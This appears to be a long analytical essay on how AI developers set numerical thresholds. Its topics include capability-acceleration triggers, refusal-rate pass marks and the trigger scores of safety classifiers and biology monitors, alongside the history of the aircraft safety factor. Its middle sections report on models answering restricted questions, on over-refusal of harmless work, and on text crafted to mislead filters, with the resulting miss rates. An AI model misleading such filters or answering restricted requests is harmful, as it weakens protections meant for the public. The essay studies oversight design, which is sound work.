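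All these figures could be correct, because they describe different companies, periods and measures. A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls isn't a sevenfold change in useful ability, and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other. A factor of two therefore means little until a developer specifies the index and the baseline, and Anthropic's policy doesn't specify an index.

### From "not yet" to "met"

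In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet" twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the leading indicators in the private report that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

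The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

By early November, the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted evidence, argued that the company already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that Anthropic did not believe that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is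 uncertain".

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. The policy lets Anthropic base a verdict on what it expects, so it can act before the acceleration is complete. But full outside review is automatic only when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. In other cases, Anthropic must arrange a review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one. A verdict about the company's pace doesn't by itself trigger either rule.

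Outsiders also have little to check the verdict against, so they have to trust METR's reading of data they cannot see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could freely give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a serious reason when the danger is acceleration itself.

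Companies could publish some data without revealing much. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. A regulator could track that share without building a capability index, though it would have to trust the ratings or repeat them.

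### A limit on prediction

At the end of November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

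Perplexity expresses a model's prediction error as a number of choices. If a model consistently gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. Pretraining loss is normally the natural logarithm of perplexity, so in this example the loss is about 2.1.

Companies would need to agree on the text and on the unit for measuring error. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1 in 16, while another splits it into two tokens and gives each 1 in 4. Both give the whole word the same probability, but the first has a perplexity of 16 and the second a perplexity of 4. Measuring error per character would remove this difference.

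Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. This training can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company close to the limit could keep improving its models this way. Obeying the limit would therefore make it track ability less and less well.

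### A common rate or a fixed level

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a minimum standard for all developers based on the rate of AI progress. They would measure that progress, establish a baseline trend, and test whether a new model breaks it. They use this approach instead of expected harm, their starting point for cyberattacks, because automated research has no single path to harm but could worsen many other risks. They describe the standard as a minimum that already covers the language used by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

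A shared procedure would stop each company from choosing the index and baseline that suit it. The procedure would still need a rule for cases like Anthropic's in November, when the company judged that it had met the threshold but that its newest released model had not.

A critic of OpenAI's Critical level proposes halting development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, instead of using a threshold based on the rate of progress. An independent body would make the decision. The critic chose two months because a good researcher working without AI needs about that long to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept. The critic calls the figure somewhat arbitrary and cares more about having a concrete commitment in advance.

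This cutoff needs no baseline because it applies to the length of the tasks a model can complete, not to how quickly that length is growing. If the horizon is now about one working week and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach two months in just under a year. To tell when that happens, METR would need many tasks that take skilled people about two months each. Most of the human completion times for its longest tasks are still estimates.

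## Refusal rates and the scores at which classifiers and monitors act

A developer that decides a model needs safeguards must also set numbers for those safeguards. It has to decide how often the model may answer requests it should refuse, and how suspicious a message must look before a filter blocks it or sends it to a reviewer.

### One restricted question in twenty

xAI's former limits, described in the first section, are a rare example of a public pass mark for refusals. They were an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted questions and a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on the MASK test.

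The limits lasted about ten months. In February 2025, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) left the thresholds for malicious use to a future version. xAI introduced both limits that August in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), kept them in the December version and dropped them in the June 2026 version.

xAI printed no reason beside either number. It had written the test questions with SecureBio, and the set included harmless questions as well as restricted ones. The limit covered only the restricted ones, so a model that refused every question about biology would have passed. The limit on dishonesty is harder to understand, because a model could lie in 49% of the cases and still meet it.

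An average answer rate of 1 in 20 can also give an attacker very different chances of success. Suppose someone needs answers to ten restricted questions. If each try at a question has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, the chance of getting all ten on the first try is about 1 in 10 trillion. With 20 tries at each question, it rises to about 1 in 85. The average is also 1 in 20 if the model always answers questions on a few topics that make up 5% of the test and reliably refuses the rest. In that case, an attacker whose ten questions all concern those topics gets every answer.

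*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the August framework, pointed out that xAI had not specified whether the limit covered attempts to trick the model. Including such attempts can decide whether a safeguard passes. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the model's input filter missed 3% of plainly worded restricted questions on biology and none on chemistry. When testers added text meant to mislead the filter, it missed more than 10% in each subject.

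The same critic found that xAI had made an exception to its limit on dishonesty. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the limit as applying to every model xAI deployed. But xAI wrote that the MASK results of Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, did not raise serious concerns because few people would use it as a general assistant. The critic called both limits "near-meaningless" because meeting them would be little evidence of safety.

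### One model, five answer rates

A refusal rate depends heavily on which requests the testers choose. In August 2026, xAI released Grok 4.6 with a model card under the name SpaceXAI. The table below combines results from the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* with results from an outside test by the biology software company LatchBio, which xAI reported in *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026).

| Requests | Share that Grok 4.6 did not refuse |
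|---|---|
| Dangerous biology questions from the developer's own set | 0% |
| Harmful requests of many kinds, in six languages | 0.93% |
| Cyber requests that are harmful or could be | 6.9% |
| The most severe questions on biology with both good and bad uses | 9.3% |
| LatchBio's 46 research tasks with a concealed hazard | 40.8% |

If the limit of 1 in 20 had applied to every set, the model would have passed on the first two and failed on the other three. The conditions also differed. For example, the developer generally tested biological knowledge without the filters that protect the public version.

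A developer can also lower a rate by mixing in easier questions. Suppose a model never answers the easy restricted questions but answers 20% of the hard ones. Its answer rate is 10% if half of the questions are hard and 4% if a fifth of them are. A pass mark therefore needs a fixed set of questions, and the set must be large enough to measure the rate. A later section covers how large.

Scores also depend on how answers are graded. Grok 4.6 gave dishonest answers in 1.9% of cases on a corrected version of MASK, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5. Both figures are far below the old limit of 50%, but the corrected version no longer counts obvious role-play as lying, so nobody can tell from them how the models would have done under the old rule. The developer also reports that Grok 4.6 is below its framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge, but readers can't check this because the framework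 gives no figures for those thresholds.

LatchBio's test also includes routine research tasks, and Grok 4.6 completed 64.8% of them. It was the only model tested that scored above 50% on both halves. In *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards*, LatchBio describes the version then in service as a significant improvement on versions it had tested before.

OpenAI publishes results of this kind without a pass mark. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the share of responses that a grading model did not find unsafe, so both refusals and harmless answers count as successes. On requests about violent crime, the agent scored 100% on OpenAI's standard test and 93.3% on a harder one modelled on real conversations. OpenAI compared the agent's results with those of an earlier model, o3, which scored 83.8% on the harder test. It planned to stop publishing results from the standard test because nearly perfect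 scores no longer showed whether a model had improved.

On difficult biology prompts from testers with relevant doctorates, the agent gave a safe response 87.9% of the time. OpenAI explains that its other safeguards have to work in the remaining 12.1% of cases. That is a fair reason not to set a pass mark for the model alone, but OpenAI could still set one for the model and its filters together.

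In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model cooperates with misuse "less than any other model we tested". This comparison is useful evidence of progress, but it could also be true of a model that still answered too many dangerous questions, if every other model tested had answered more.

Even with a fixed set of prompts, the result depends on how testers count refusals. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how well Claude models screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins and 7% of the harmless sequences, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% and 38%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either. The share of toxins caught differed by about a factor of ten depending on whether the researchers left refusals out or counted each one as a detection.

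Suppose a model refuses to look at 76 of 100 toxins and flags 2 of the other 24. Excluding the refusals gives a detection rate of 8%, and counting them as detections gives 78%. The first method discards the cases in which the model was most cautious, while the second credits it with screening sequences that it may have refused to read.

### When to flag a message

For a filter, the number to choose is the trigger score. Lowering it catches more harmful messages but also stops more harmless ones.

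If the developer can put a cost on each kind of error, decision theory gives the best place for the cutoff. Let p be the chance that a message is harmful, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Flagging the message has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, since it does damage only if the message is harmless. Letting the message through has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

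p > F / (F + M).

If a false alarm costs €1 and a miss costs €999, the system should flag every message with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. The flood siren in the first section follows the same rule. A needless evacuation costs the town €100,000, and a missed flood costs it €9.9 million more than an evacuation would have. The siren should therefore sound when the chance of a flood is above 0.1 / (0.1 + 9.9), or 1 in 100.

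Developers rarely indicate their values for F and M. xAI came closest in September, when it said it considers the risk from wrongly refusing biological work "as equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use", arguing that such refusals make it harder for health workers and researchers to detect outbreaks early. If one wrong refusal did as much harm as one missed attacker, the cutoff would be 1/2, and the filter would let through a message with a 40% chance of coming from someone building a weapon. xAI probably meant that the small harms from many refusals add up to as much as a rare disaster. In that case the cutoff would be far lower, but nobody could calculate it without knowing how common each kind of error is.

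The rule also requires a probability, and a classifier's raw score usually isn't one. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, and it gives a message a score of 0.99. In the training mix, 99 of every 100 messages with that score would be harmful. If only one message in a million is harmful in real use, a message with the same score has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful.

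### Ten harmful conversations in ten million

The share of a filter's alarms that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 10 of them are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. Each day the filter produces about 10 true alarms and 10,000 false ones.

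Only about one alarm in a thousand is real, even though the filter correctly passes 99.9% of harmless conversations. For half of its alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

A filter like this may still be worth having. It raises about 1,050 false alarms for each harmful conversation it catches, which is worthwhile for a developer who considers a miss as bad as 10,000 false alarms. But the developer can't tell from that average whether the trigger score is set correctly. Suppose a lower score would raise the catch rate to 98% and the false positive rate to 0.5%. On average, the filter would catch 0.3 more harmful conversations a day and raise 40,000 more false alarms, or more than 130,000 for each extra catch. That is far above 10,000, so the developer should reject the change.

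Many developers can't estimate how much harm a miss would do, especially if the danger is a weapon that nobody has yet built with a model's help. They can instead set the cutoff by a practical limit, such as the number of reviewers. If reviewers spend five minutes on each flagged conversation, 10,000 alarms take about 830 hours, a day's work for 104 people on eight-hour shifts. A company with 20 reviewers can check 1,920 conversations a day. It would have to raise the trigger score until the false positive rate fell to about 0.02%, and accept the resulting catch rate.

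In that case, staffing determines the cutoff, as it did in the proposal to limit the EU's strictest scrutiny to the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

When a filter blocks messages without human review, users' patience with wrong refusals limits its false positive rate. Someone who has ten conversations a day gets a wrong refusal about once in 100 days at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and about once in 10 days at 1%. A filter for chemical weapons will wrongly refuse chemists far more often than that, and most other people will never notice it.

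A second check can reduce the false alarms. Suppose a first stage that uses little compute catches 99% of the harmful conversations and flags 5% of the harmless ones. It passes about 500,000 conversations, a twentieth of the traffic, to a more accurate second stage that uses more compute. The second stage catches 96% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest. Together the two stages still catch 95% of the harmful conversations, but the false alarms fall from 10,000 to 1,000.

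This works only if the second stage can identify the harmless conversations among those the first flagged. If it wrongly flags 2% of them instead of 0.2%, the number of false alarms is back at 10,000. The second stage can't catch anything the first one missed, so the first needs a low trigger score.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detail about how it sets such cutoffs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters trained on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted subjects. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. One classifier checks what the user writes. Another scores the model's answer after every token and stops the answer as soon as the score passes the cutoff.

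An early prototype, designed mainly for robustness, refused far too much. For the improved version, Sharma and colleagues tried different pairs of trigger scores for the two classifiers and kept the pair that blocked the most test attacks within three limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to refusals in longer conversations, and the false positive rate on single questions could be at most 5%. On OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, the classifiers could add at most 5 percentage points to refusals.

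The team therefore fixed maximum rates before it chose the trigger scores. It didn't explain why it set one limit at 0.5% and the others at 5%. None of the limits applied to Anthropic's own traffic, which the team used to measure the result.

On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Given sampling error alone, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points. With the filters, the system blocked more than 95% of the test attacks, compared with 14% without them, and took 23.7% more computation to run.

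The average again hides differences between users, because false positives increased more noticeably on questions about chemistry. The rate also depended on which subjects were restricted. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with a different constitution, the false positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%, more than four times the 0.38-point increase, and they called that acceptable as well.

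A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the earlier system's compute use and 0.38% refusal rate had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues had cited the same two figures as evidence that it was viable. The refusal rate Anthropic considered tolerable had evidently fallen, though neither paper specifies it.

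The new system has two stages. The first is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model produces internally while it writes an answer, so it takes almost no compute to run. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

Both stages read the answer together with the question. During training, Cunningham and colleagues also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time. A filter that checks every token has many chances to make a mistake, and without averaging, a single odd word could stop a harmless answer.

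In December 2025, the team tried the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. Out of 10 million conversations, that would be about 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of a single-stage version that also read questions and answers together.

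This time the researchers had a target refusal rate, so they set the trigger score of each classifier they compared to flag 0.1% of WildChat. In the two-stage systems, only the final decision needs such a target. For the first stage of an earlier two-stage version, they chose a trigger score low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks, and accepted that about a tenth of all traffic would go to the second stage.

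They gave no reason for 0.1%. It is a round number, and probably a judgement about what users will put up with. It also implies a limit on how many extra refusals are acceptable to catch one more harmful conversation, whether or not anyone worked it out. If raising the rate to 0.2% would catch one more harmful conversation in 10 million, a developer that stays at 0.1% has in effect decided that the catch isn't worth 10,000 more refusals.

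The refusal rate fell nearly eightfold, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but part of that fall comes from where the cutoff was set. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and set its cutoff for the 0.1% target, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The new system's rate is about a third lower than that.

The newer design also seemed to miss less. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. One case is too few to be sure of an improvement, because the confidence interval for the new rate includes the older rate.

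Classifiers and probes set to the same rate on one set of conversations can have different rates on another. With the same 0.1% target on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A developer that looked only at WildChat would have thought them equally strict.

### OpenAI's biology monitor

OpenAI chose a minimum catch rate, rather than a maximum refusal rate, for the first stage of ChatGPT agent's biology monitor. The company released the agent, a model that can browse the web and use other tools, in July 2025. The monitor's first stage is a fast classifier that determines whether a text concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides which category of OpenAI's biological threat list the text falls under, if any, and whether the user may see it. The monitor checks the user's messages, the agent's tool use and its final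 answers.

OpenAI set the trigger score of the first stage to catch at least 95% of texts about biology. In testing it caught 96%, and 73.7% of the texts it flagged were about biology. The second stage caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in its own test, and 64.7% of its flags were correct. OpenAI said it prioritized a high catch rate even though the monitor would sometimes block safe uses. That is a reason for a high minimum, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI chose 95% rather than 90% or 99%.

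The product of the two catch rates, about 80%, is a poor estimate of how much dangerous content the monitor stops. OpenAI deliberately made the second test hard by including borderline cases and examples that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The first stage's figure covers all of biology, and dangerous requests may be easier or harder to recognise than the rest. Neither figure includes the agent's own refusals.

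The share of correct flags doesn't carry over to real use either, because it depends on the base rate. If a fifth of the examples in the second test were dangerous, the published figures would mean that the monitor wrongly flagged about 11% of the safe ones. If it made errors at the same rates on real biology conversations, and 1 in 10,000 of those was dangerous, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its flags would be correct. Ordinary questions are easier to judge than this test, so the monitor probably does much better than that. The published table can't confirm this, because it contains no false positive rate for real traffic.

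A catch rate of 84% per message may still be enough if an attacker has to send many messages. OpenAI believes that someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months, and it scans conversations for such users and bans them. If a monitor caught only 30% of dangerous messages, and each detection were independent, someone who sent 20 of them would have a 99.9% chance of triggering it at least once. Detections are unlikely to be independent in practice, because a monitor that misses one message will often miss similar ones.

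False alarms add up in the same way. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per message, a biologist who sends 1,000 harmless messages has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A developer that bans users after a single alarm would need a much higher trigger score than a developer that only blocks the flagged message. OpenAI uses automated systems and human experts to decide on bans.

### Why the scores stay secret

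Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published a trigger score with these results. Cunningham and colleagues give the weights in their formula but not the total at which the system refuses. Sharma and colleagues left out some details "to preserve system security". OpenAI wrote a fuller internal report on its safeguards and withheld the parts that might help attackers.

Some evidence supports the security argument. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute its policy text and its monitor's reasoning, neither of which is public, and reported that this helped the institute find weaknesses. An attacker who knew exactly how a filter makes its decisions would have a similar advantage. Detailed catch rates could also help an attacker if they showed which subjects the filter handles worst.

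An outsider would learn very little from the trigger score alone. A score of 0.7 from one classifier may mean the same as 0.2 from another, and the scale can shift each time a developer retrains the classifier. A catch rate and a false positive rate are more informative if the developer also describes the test. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of these figures, so they apparently don't consider all of them dangerous to disclose.

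The reasons for the targets are even less sensitive. Anthropic could explain why it aimed for 0.1%, and OpenAI why it asked for 95%, without revealing how the filters work. They could also state how many wrong refusals they would accept to stop one dangerous conversation, which would let outsiders judge whether the cutoff is too strict or too lenient.

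## The aircraft safety factor of 1.5

Aircraft engineers have relied on a safety factor of 1.5 for more than 90 years, and nobody derived that number from a tolerated level of harm either.

The limit load is the largest load that engineers expect a structure to meet in service. The ultimate load is the limit load multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5. If the limit load on a wing is 100 tonnes, the wing must hold 150 tonnes without breaking. Up to the limit load, the wing may bend but must not permanently change shape in a harmful way.

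### From 2 to 1.5

In the 1920s, American rules gave designers a single strength figure, the load a structure had to hold before it failed, as a multiple of the aircraft's weight. Engineers generally believed this was about twice the largest load a pilot would probably impose. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history of US Air Force practice, describes this factor of 2 as more an opinion than a finding. In 1924, the army pilot James Doolittle pulled up sharply in a fighter with a design figure of 8.5 and recorded a load of 7.8 times its weight, which left a margin of 9%.

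The army's air arm, later called the Air Corps, raised the figure for fighters to 12. The highest measured loads were around 8, so this gave a factor of about 1.5, as Ebner (1957) points out in *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements*.

The Air Corps first required a safety factor of 1.5 in 1930, and only for tails. Engineers calculated the load on the tail and added 50%. Flight tests of a Boeing fighter around that time measured tail loads of about two thirds of the design load. One report on the tests assumed a factor of 2 and concluded that the design loads were too low. Another assumed 1.5 and cited the same measurements as support. Muller and Schmid judge that the data could not statistically establish either factor.

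In March 1934, the Air Corps formally required a safety factor of 1.5 for aircraft design in general. It wanted a single factor, unlike the Navy, which had several, and it already had a precedent in the rule for tails. Civil rules included 1.5 by that October. American law still requires it for airliners, unless another rule specifies a different factor.

In the NASA paper *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, Zipay, Modlin and Larsen compare the factor of 1.5 to the rules of baseball because it has no single origin. It came out of years of building aircraft and measuring loads, and engineers kept it partly because aircraft with an implied factor of 1.5 were flying safely. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps' 1936 structural specification, similarly recalled that pilots regularly reached two thirds or more of the design figure without damaging the structures.

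Shanley, who worked on the civil rules, had a more practical reason. If a fighter can hold 12 times its weight, a factor of 2 limits the pilot to loads of 6 times its weight, while a factor of 1.5 allows 8. The lower factor therefore let existing aircraft keep flying as they already did. Safe flights at 1.5 were good evidence that the margin was enough for the aircraft and pilots of the day, but they couldn't show that 1.4 would have been too little.

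### The aluminium story

A popular explanation for the factor of 1.5 is based on the properties of aluminium. An overloaded metal part first yields, meaning it stays bent after the load is removed, and breaks only at a higher load. If its breaking strength is 1.5 times its yield strength, a part that just avoids yielding at the limit load will hold until 1.5 times that load, so the safety factor adds no weight.

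In *White Paper on Factors of Safety*, another NASA document, Raju, Stadler and colleagues (2012) write that 17ST, the common alloy of 1932, had a ratio of 1.5, and that engineers therefore accepted the "arbitrary" factor.

The breaking strength of the alloy 24ST was close to 1.5 times its yield strength. This match probably made the factor of 1.5 easier to accept, but it doesn't explain where the number came from. The Air Corps had applied the factor to tails before it began using 24ST. Zipay and colleagues list 17ST sheet with a breaking strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch and a yield strength of 32,000, a ratio of 1.72. Their table alone doesn't rule out a material basis for the factor, because spruce in bending and a widely used steel also had ratios just above 1.5. But Epstein said that the Air Corps had not based the factor on material properties, and the factor stayed the same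 when materials changed. By 1957, according to Ebner, the ratio for modern materials had fallen to between about 1.1 and 1.25.

### What the extra half is for

In 1939, the head of the Air Corps' structures branch seriously considered lowering the factor because newer alloys yielded closer to their breaking point. The Air Corps kept the factor unchanged after hearing that it allowed for many uncertainties, including metal fatigue, errors in stress analysis and variation in the thickness of parts. It might even help an aircraft hit by shell fire.

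Zipay and colleagues give a shorter list of what the factor covers: accidental loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. For example, a Space Shuttle rule let analysts assume a thickness of up to 1.1 times the minimum on the drawing, so a part made at the minimum could be about 9% thinner than assumed.

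They say the factor is not meant to cover faulty analysis, poor design or manufacturing mistakes such as misdrilled holes, though it may save a badly made part by luck. It is also not meant to cover variation in materials, because the strength values engineers use already include a statistical margin.

Raju and colleagues disagree with much of this, and Ebner's older list differs from both.

| Source of error | Ebner | Raju and colleagues | Zipay and colleagues |
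|---|---|---|---|
| Loads larger than expected | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Inaccurate stress analysis | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Variation in materials | Covered | Covered, unless it is major | Not covered |
| Variation in manufacture | Covered | Covered | Covered only within tolerance |

Engineers have agreed on the factor of 1.5 for decades without agreeing on its purpose. The disagreement matters because the same margin has to cover both errors in the analysis and unexpectedly high loads. If a faulty analysis leaves a wing 20% weaker than calculated, the wing will break at 1.2 times the limit load instead of 1.5, and a violent gust may then destroy it.

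Such gusts do happen. In 1966, a Boeing 707 broke up over Gotemba in Japan in turbulence that imposed a load considerably above the design limit. In 1985, a Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes before the crew regained control, and the people on board felt up to five times normal gravity. The American design limit for large aircraft in Ebner's day was 2.5 times normal gravity, and multiplying it by the safety factor of 1.5 gives an ultimate load of 3.75. By that standard, the 747 survived more than the ultimate load, so it must have been stronger than the rules required or lighter than its design weight.

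### A factor of what?

An aircraft's required strength depends on both the safety factor and the limit load it multiplies. Germany's last pre-war rules used a factor of 1.8, compared with 1.5 in the United States, but required slightly less strength for very large aircraft. The German rules assumed a limit load of 2.0 times the weight and the American rules assumed 2.5, so the required strengths were 3.6 and 3.75 times the weight. Ebner concluded that both the factors and the assumed loads were empirical quantities with "hardly any physical significance".

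A simplified model from Zipay and colleagues assumes that loads follow a normal distribution, here centred on zero, and that every aircraft breaks at exactly the ultimate load. If the limit load is three standard deviations above the mean, about one load in 740 exceeds it. With a factor of 1.5, the ultimate load is 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, and about 3.4 loads in a million exceed it. With a factor of 1.4, about 13 in a million do, roughly four times as many. But if engineers set the limit load at two standard deviations and keep the factor of 1.5, about 1,350 loads in a million will break the aircraft.

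In this model, the choice of limit load matters far more than the choice between a factor of 1.4 and 1.5. Real loads don't follow the normal curve as closely. Aviation also has direct targets for the probability of failure, which the next section covers. AI cutoffs have the same weakness as the safety factor when a developer states the score but not how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance.

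### How spacecraft came to use 1.4

The Air Force chose 1.4 for one rocket, the booster for the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a planned spaceplane. Its engineers wanted to save weight, but they were unsure how flight loads and heat would affect large pressurised tanks, so they also required that the structure not yield below 1.1 times the limit load. They intended 1.4 for this booster only, and only in combination with the yield requirement.

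NASA's spaceflight programmes accepted a safety factor of 1.4 and a yield factor of only 1.0. To make up for the smaller margin, engineers reduced the chance that a spacecraft would exceed its limit load, for example by updating the flight software on launch day to control the loads during ascent.

Lowering the safety factor from 1.5 to 1.4 reduces structural weight by only about 4%, according to a formula based on aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950. In that formula, structural weight is proportional to the safety factor raised to the power 0.604, so the change multiplies the weight by (1.4 / 1.5)^0.604, or about 0.96.

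In the early 1990s, NASA asked structural engineers from across the agency to agree on minimum factors, because its centres had different rules and sometimes had to verify identical hardware twice. The resulting 1996 standard set a minimum of 1.4 for metal structures. Engineers from crewed and robotic programmes agreed on this number as a matter of judgement, because a lower one would save too little weight to justify the added risk.

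A safety factor of 2.0 spread in a similar way. Early in the Shuttle programme, engineers allowed it for modifications to payloads that had already passed tests at their ultimate load. Designers elsewhere began to assume that using 2.0 let them skip strength tests altogether, which Zipay and colleagues call unacceptable.

After the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, the accident investigators told NASA to restore the 1.4 factor for the rings that attached the boosters to the fuel tank, because tests had found the metal weaker than the design required. Raju and colleagues then audited four projects and found that most of the hardware met 1.4, but that NASA had granted exceptions. The team recommended that projects record any lower factor as a waiver instead of relaxing the requirement, and that no waiver serve as a precedent. A waiver leaves the original number in force, so everyone can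 see which projects fell short of it. AI developers have more often rewritten the requirement, as xAI did with its limit of 1 in 20.

### Why engineers could trust it

Nobody ever supplied a derivation for 1.5. In 1978, Muller and Schmid wrote that the factor did not correspond to any specific level of safety, and that it was difficult to judge how much lowering it to 1.4 would reduce safety. Engineers could still trust it, because they had good ways to find out if it was too low.

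A load is a physical quantity that instruments can record in flight and testers can apply to a wing on the ground. Testers can also keep adding load until the wing breaks, which shows how much margin it had. The Air Force normally kept its test aircraft below 80% of certain design loads until ground tests had reached the ultimate load. Aircraft then made many flights in ordinary service, and investigators studied the ones that broke up.

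The technology also changed slowly enough for old experience to apply to new aircraft. When it changed faster, a factor of 1.5 was no longer enough. Stronger aluminium alloys let designers make parts thinner, but they resisted repeated loads no better than weaker alloys. Ebner calculated that a part made of one such alloy would need a factor of 2.3 to last ten million miles. Engineers responded with separate fatigue tests and structures that could survive the failure of one part, and kept 1.5 for single heavy loads.

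### Anthropic's fourfold interval and sixfold buffer

AI developers have little of this evidence, but Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained a similar margin. To avoid training a model past a dangerous level before anyone had tested it, Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute". Effective compute is roughly the training compute that a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Anthropic also promised to test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

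Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that its tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous. It explained that a model could overshoot a threshold because developers train models in discrete sizes and serious tests take time. It made the buffer larger than the interval between tests so that training could safely continue while a test was under way.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the tests give a warning once the model reaches 100 units. In the worst case, testers examine the model at 99 units, just too early for a warning, and not again until 396. Its effective compute can then grow by a factor of about 1.5 before it becomes dangerous. This presumably matches the aircraft factor by coincidence.

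The 6 therefore follows partly from the 4, but Anthropic gave no reason for the 4 and no estimate of how much a model would grow during testing. It also had to find a test result that a model would reach with a sixth of the dangerous amount of effective compute. For its tests of whether a model could act on its own, it set the cutoff at half the tasks, and counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries. Anthropic called this cutoff conservative and said the cutoff implemented the buffer, but published no data connecting half the tasks to a factor of six. If the real buffer was only threefold, the model in the example would become dangerous at 300 units, and the test at 396 would come too late.

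Under the policy, Anthropic would then lock down access to the model, decide whether to delete it, and change the policy to prevent a repeat, for instance by testing more often.

Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer in October 2024, after 13 months. In its policy's changelog, the company explained that the science of evaluations was not "mature enough" to say precisely how large a buffer should be. It would instead informally estimate how further scaling and research would affect test results. It kept the fourfold interval but extended the three-month interval to six months, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and develop better methods.

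*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the new version, called the schedule weaker than the original. Anthropic now promised to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due, but the critic wanted a firm commitment to one at least every six months. An Anthropic employee, replying to the critique on a separate point, said that the company's models had been far from the thresholds. If so, the buffer had never been needed, and nobody had learned whether a buffer of six was too large or too small.

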